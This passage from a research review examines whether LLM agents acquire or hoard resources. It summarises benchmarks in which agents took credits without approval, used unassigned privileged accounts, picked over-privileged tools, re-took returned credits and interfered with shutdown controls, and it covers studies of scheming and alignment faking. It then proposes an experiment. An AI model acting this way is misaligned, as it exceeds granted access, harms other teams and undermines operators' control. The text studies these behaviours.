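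The narrower tools gave temporary errors at first, which made agents more likely to use a powerful tool. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in 5 tasks, used one after trying one narrower tool in 13 tasks, and used one after trying two narrower tools in 35 tasks. Yang and colleagues suggested that repeated failures made agents doubt that the narrower tools would work. That is a response to uncertainty, but the agent uses the extra authority to finish its current task, not to prepare for a later one.

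One of the benchmark's five types of excess authority, "temporal persistence", sounds closer to keeping a resource too long. Rates for this type ranged from 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 53% for MiniMax-M2.7. But the agent is still choosing a tool for its current task and never has to decide whether to give up access it already has.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, repeated the tasks with eight models and added a note to each tool's description giving its level of privilege and a cost from 1 to 10. These notes reduced premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while similar notes about response times did not. On most models, the privilege notes mainly delayed the use of a powerful tool until the agent had tried the others. On seven of the eight models, adding an instruction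 to use as little privilege as possible raised the share of tasks that agents completed without a powerful tool.

Agents can therefore take the cost of authority into account when they can see it. But this cost was only a label and did not reduce the agent's score. Agents might respond differently if it did.

### Taking credits and computing quota

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether agents take shortcuts to finish a task, including ones that break the rules. Its seven simulated office tasks include two that involve acquiring credits or computing capacity.

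In the budget task, a team's cloud credits are running out and its services will soon slow down. The agent can scale back the services and request more credits, or take credits from another team without the required approval. In the quota task, the agent has to submit a computing job before a deadline. It can use its assigned account and ask for a larger quota, or use a more privileged account that it wasn't assigned.

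Each of the seven tasks had eight versions, and ten models attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. Agents took a shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. The table shows five of the versions, with counts combined across all seven tasks. The middle three counts are calculated from the differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reported.

| Version | Shortcuts in 210 runs | Rate |
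|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 | 1.9% |
| Rules vague, official route open | 14 | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but not useful | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

The rate fell by 7.6 percentage points when a permitted shortcut no longer helped with the task. This suggests that agents were taking things for immediate use more than to keep in reserve. An agent that liked to have spare credits could have taken them in the fourth version without breaking any rule. The order of events also supports this interpretation. An audit confirmed that 83 of the 86 shortcuts served the agent's task, and in 74 of those runs the agent had tried the official route first. Telling agents that success was critical did not change the rate.

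This is only weak evidence against hedging, however. Each run ended with its task, so the agent had no later decisions in which spare credits might be useful and no new information to wait for. Even an agent that hedges would have left the credits alone. The 7.6-point difference also covers all seven tasks, some of which concern shutdown or maintenance controls instead of credits or quotas. The budget task and two others accounted for 73 of the 86 shortcuts. The quota task and the other three produced only 13 in 960 runs, too few to show much about how agents treat computing quotas.

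Agents took different amounts in different runs of the budget task. GLM-5.1 was still 500 credits short and took exactly that amount from the other team. Gemini 3 Flash finished another run with 580 credits when the projected shortfall was 80, which might have been a deliberate reserve or a poor estimate. GPT-5.5 took nothing and reported that the problem remained.

Neither the budget task nor the quota task tests whether an agent will give up a resource, because the agent starts without the extra resource and nobody asks for it back. In a follow-up experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro returned some credits it had taken, citing the rule against such transfers, but later decided that the rule did not apply and took them again. It needed the credits throughout, so the episode does not show what an agent does with a resource it may or may not need.

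A third task comes closer to testing whether agents are reluctant to give up resources. Each agent started with a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that the operator would soon shut down. Some agents interfered with the shutdown controls or the submission process. But the agents still had work to submit, so they still had a use for the machine. The experiment did not vary whether an agent could get another machine or would learn more about its needs.

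The results also varied between models. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 shortcuts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all since released newer models, which may behave differently.

### Other tests of instrumental behaviour

*Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents*, a March 2026 study by Mia Hopman and colleagues, included resource acquisition. According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, agents in the study rarely schemed in realistic scenarios, but the rate was highly sensitive to prompt wording that encouraged them to act independently. The study counted an agent as scheming only if it covertly pursued a goal that did not come from its task, so an agent that openly kept a spare resource would not have counted.

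*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) simulated agents in a landscape with two energy-rich areas. Once the agents had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit, those running on GPT-4.1-mini settled down, while those running on GPT-4o kept exploring. The GPT-4.1-mini agents behaved somewhat like savers who have reached their target. The GPT-4o agents' behaviour is harder to interpret, because an agent can explore without wanting more energy.

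Training can also change how often a model expresses instrumental aims. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the same 76 prompts to publicly released copies of the language model OLMo-3-7B-Think saved at successive stages of training. Another language model judged whether the written answers showed instrumental reasoning. The rate was 25.0% after the model had learned from example answers. It rose to 46.1% near the start of a later stage, reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, and fell to 11.8% in the final model.

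A second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers at the peak, so the height of the peak is doubtful. The two agreed on 88% of the final model's answers, which makes the low final rate more credible. The benchmark's six categories are evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deception; none is resource acquisition. The study's main relevance to resource acquisition is that a result from one stage of training may not hold at the next.

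### What stated prices can show

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler found that people asked more for a mug than others would pay for one. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, put similar questions to several small open models. In one prompt, they told the model that it had just received a new item, such as a mug, a notebook or an umbrella, and asked for the lowest price it would accept. In another, they told the model that it did not own the item and asked for the highest price it would pay.

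In the neutral condition, which left out the emotional cues used elsewhere, every tested model's average selling price was lower than its average buying price. Qwen3-4B would sell for $5.17 and buy for $7.89 on average. These prices are averages over several items, and no trades took place, but a model that traded a single item at those prices would be open to a money pump, losing up to $2.72 each time it bought the item and sold it back.

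This is the reverse of both the gap that hedging can produce and the endowment effect. The prompts described ordinary goods and did not mention any information that would arrive later, so hedging would have produced no gap in either direction. The result therefore does not show that the models would fail to hedge.

Tak and colleagues tested whether the models had taken selling to mean getting rid of something unwanted. Qwen3-4B's average selling price was $3.84 when they told it that it wanted to get rid of the item, and $4.13 when they told it that the item was an unexpected gift and that someone else wanted to buy it. Both were well below its buying price, so this interpretation could not fully explain the gap. The researchers suggested that models trained to be helpful may give a price that seems fair instead of the lowest they would accept.

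The prices a model gives also depend on how the experimenter asks for them. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) told models what an item was worth to them, between $0 and $49, and had them bid in auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy in such an auction is to bid the item's full value. In sealed auctions, GPT-4o bid $3.30 too little on average and Gemma 3 27B $5.30. When the price rose step by step and the models only had to decide whether to stay in, the average shortfalls shrank to $0.50 and $0.30. Zhu and colleagues chose older models that still made such mistakes, and found that more capable ones had little room to improve. Still, an experimenter who wants to learn from a model's prices should first check that it can price something whose value it knows.

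Choices are probably better evidence than stated prices. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) found, across ten models, that reported feelings about gains and losses were systematic but not fully tied to the models' choices. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose between travel options instead of asking them for prices, then used a statistical model of the choices to estimate how much each feature was worth to them. The same method could estimate how much an agent must be paid to give up a resource.

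Choices can also have causes other than hedging. In a simulated market in *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), AI traders were more willing to sell assets that had risen above their purchase price than assets that had fallen below it, even after controlling for the traders' own forecasts. They did this although the asset's underlying value was constant and public. These traders may have held on to an asset because of what they paid for it. An experiment can avoid this by giving the agent the resource for free.

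### An experiment that would test the claim

A direct test would vary whether the agent starts with the resource, whether it can get the resource back later, and whether more information will arrive. The resource would be the spare computing block from the first example, and the agent's score would replace money.

The agent would work on a two-stage project and try to earn as many points as possible. It would have a one in four chance of needing the block in the second stage. As before, running the job would earn 100 points if the job was needed and lose 40 otherwise, and keeping the block until the second stage would lose 10. In half the runs, the agent would start with a block and could keep or return it. In the other half, it would start without one and could buy one for 20 points.

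In half of each group, the agent could also buy a block for 20 in the second stage, while in the rest it could not get one then. Some agents would learn whether the job was needed before deciding whether to run it, and others would decide without knowing. The holding values below follow from the formula for B.

| Block available later | News before the decision to run | Holding value (B) | Hedging agent with a block | Hedging agent without one |
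|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 15 | Keeps it | Does not buy |
| Yes, for 20 | Yes | −5 | Returns it | Does not buy |
| No | No | −10 | Returns it | Does not buy |
| Yes, for 20 | No | −10 | Returns it | Does not buy |

A hedging agent would keep the block only in the first row. An agent that favoured whatever it already had would tend to keep it in every row, and one that wanted resources only for immediate use would return it in every row.

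Some of the agents that start without a block should be able to take one for free, like the choosers in the mug experiments. If the agents that started with a block kept it more often than these agents took one, ownership itself would have an effect that hedging cannot explain.

Researchers could also offer to pay the agent to return the block. In the first row, a hedging agent would refuse 5 points and accept 25. Researchers could also add a third stage after the news, with another fee of 10 and no further use for the block. A hedging agent would let the block go, while one that accumulated resources for their own sake would keep paying.

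The agent should have to state whether it is keeping or returning the block, so that a process left running by accident does not count as reluctance. The operator should make clear that either choice is acceptable, since an agent might otherwise return the block just to be obedient.

The experiment should also have a version in which the agent finds the terms in ordinary documents as it works, as agents did in the budget and quota tasks. A model that saw all the figures in one prompt might simply calculate the answer, which would show that it can hedge but not that it tends to. In Tak and colleagues' gambling tasks, Qwen3-4B almost always chose the option with the higher expected value when it reasoned before answering.

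Reliably distinguishing a 20% keeping rate from a 10% rate would take about 200 runs per condition, or 1,600 runs per model across the eight main conditions. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues estimated that repeating their 1,680 runs would cost about $300, so this should be affordable.

In another version, the operator would ask for the block back. If agents refused more often in the first row than in the others, option value would be contributing to their disobedience. If they refused equally often in every row, something else would be causing it.
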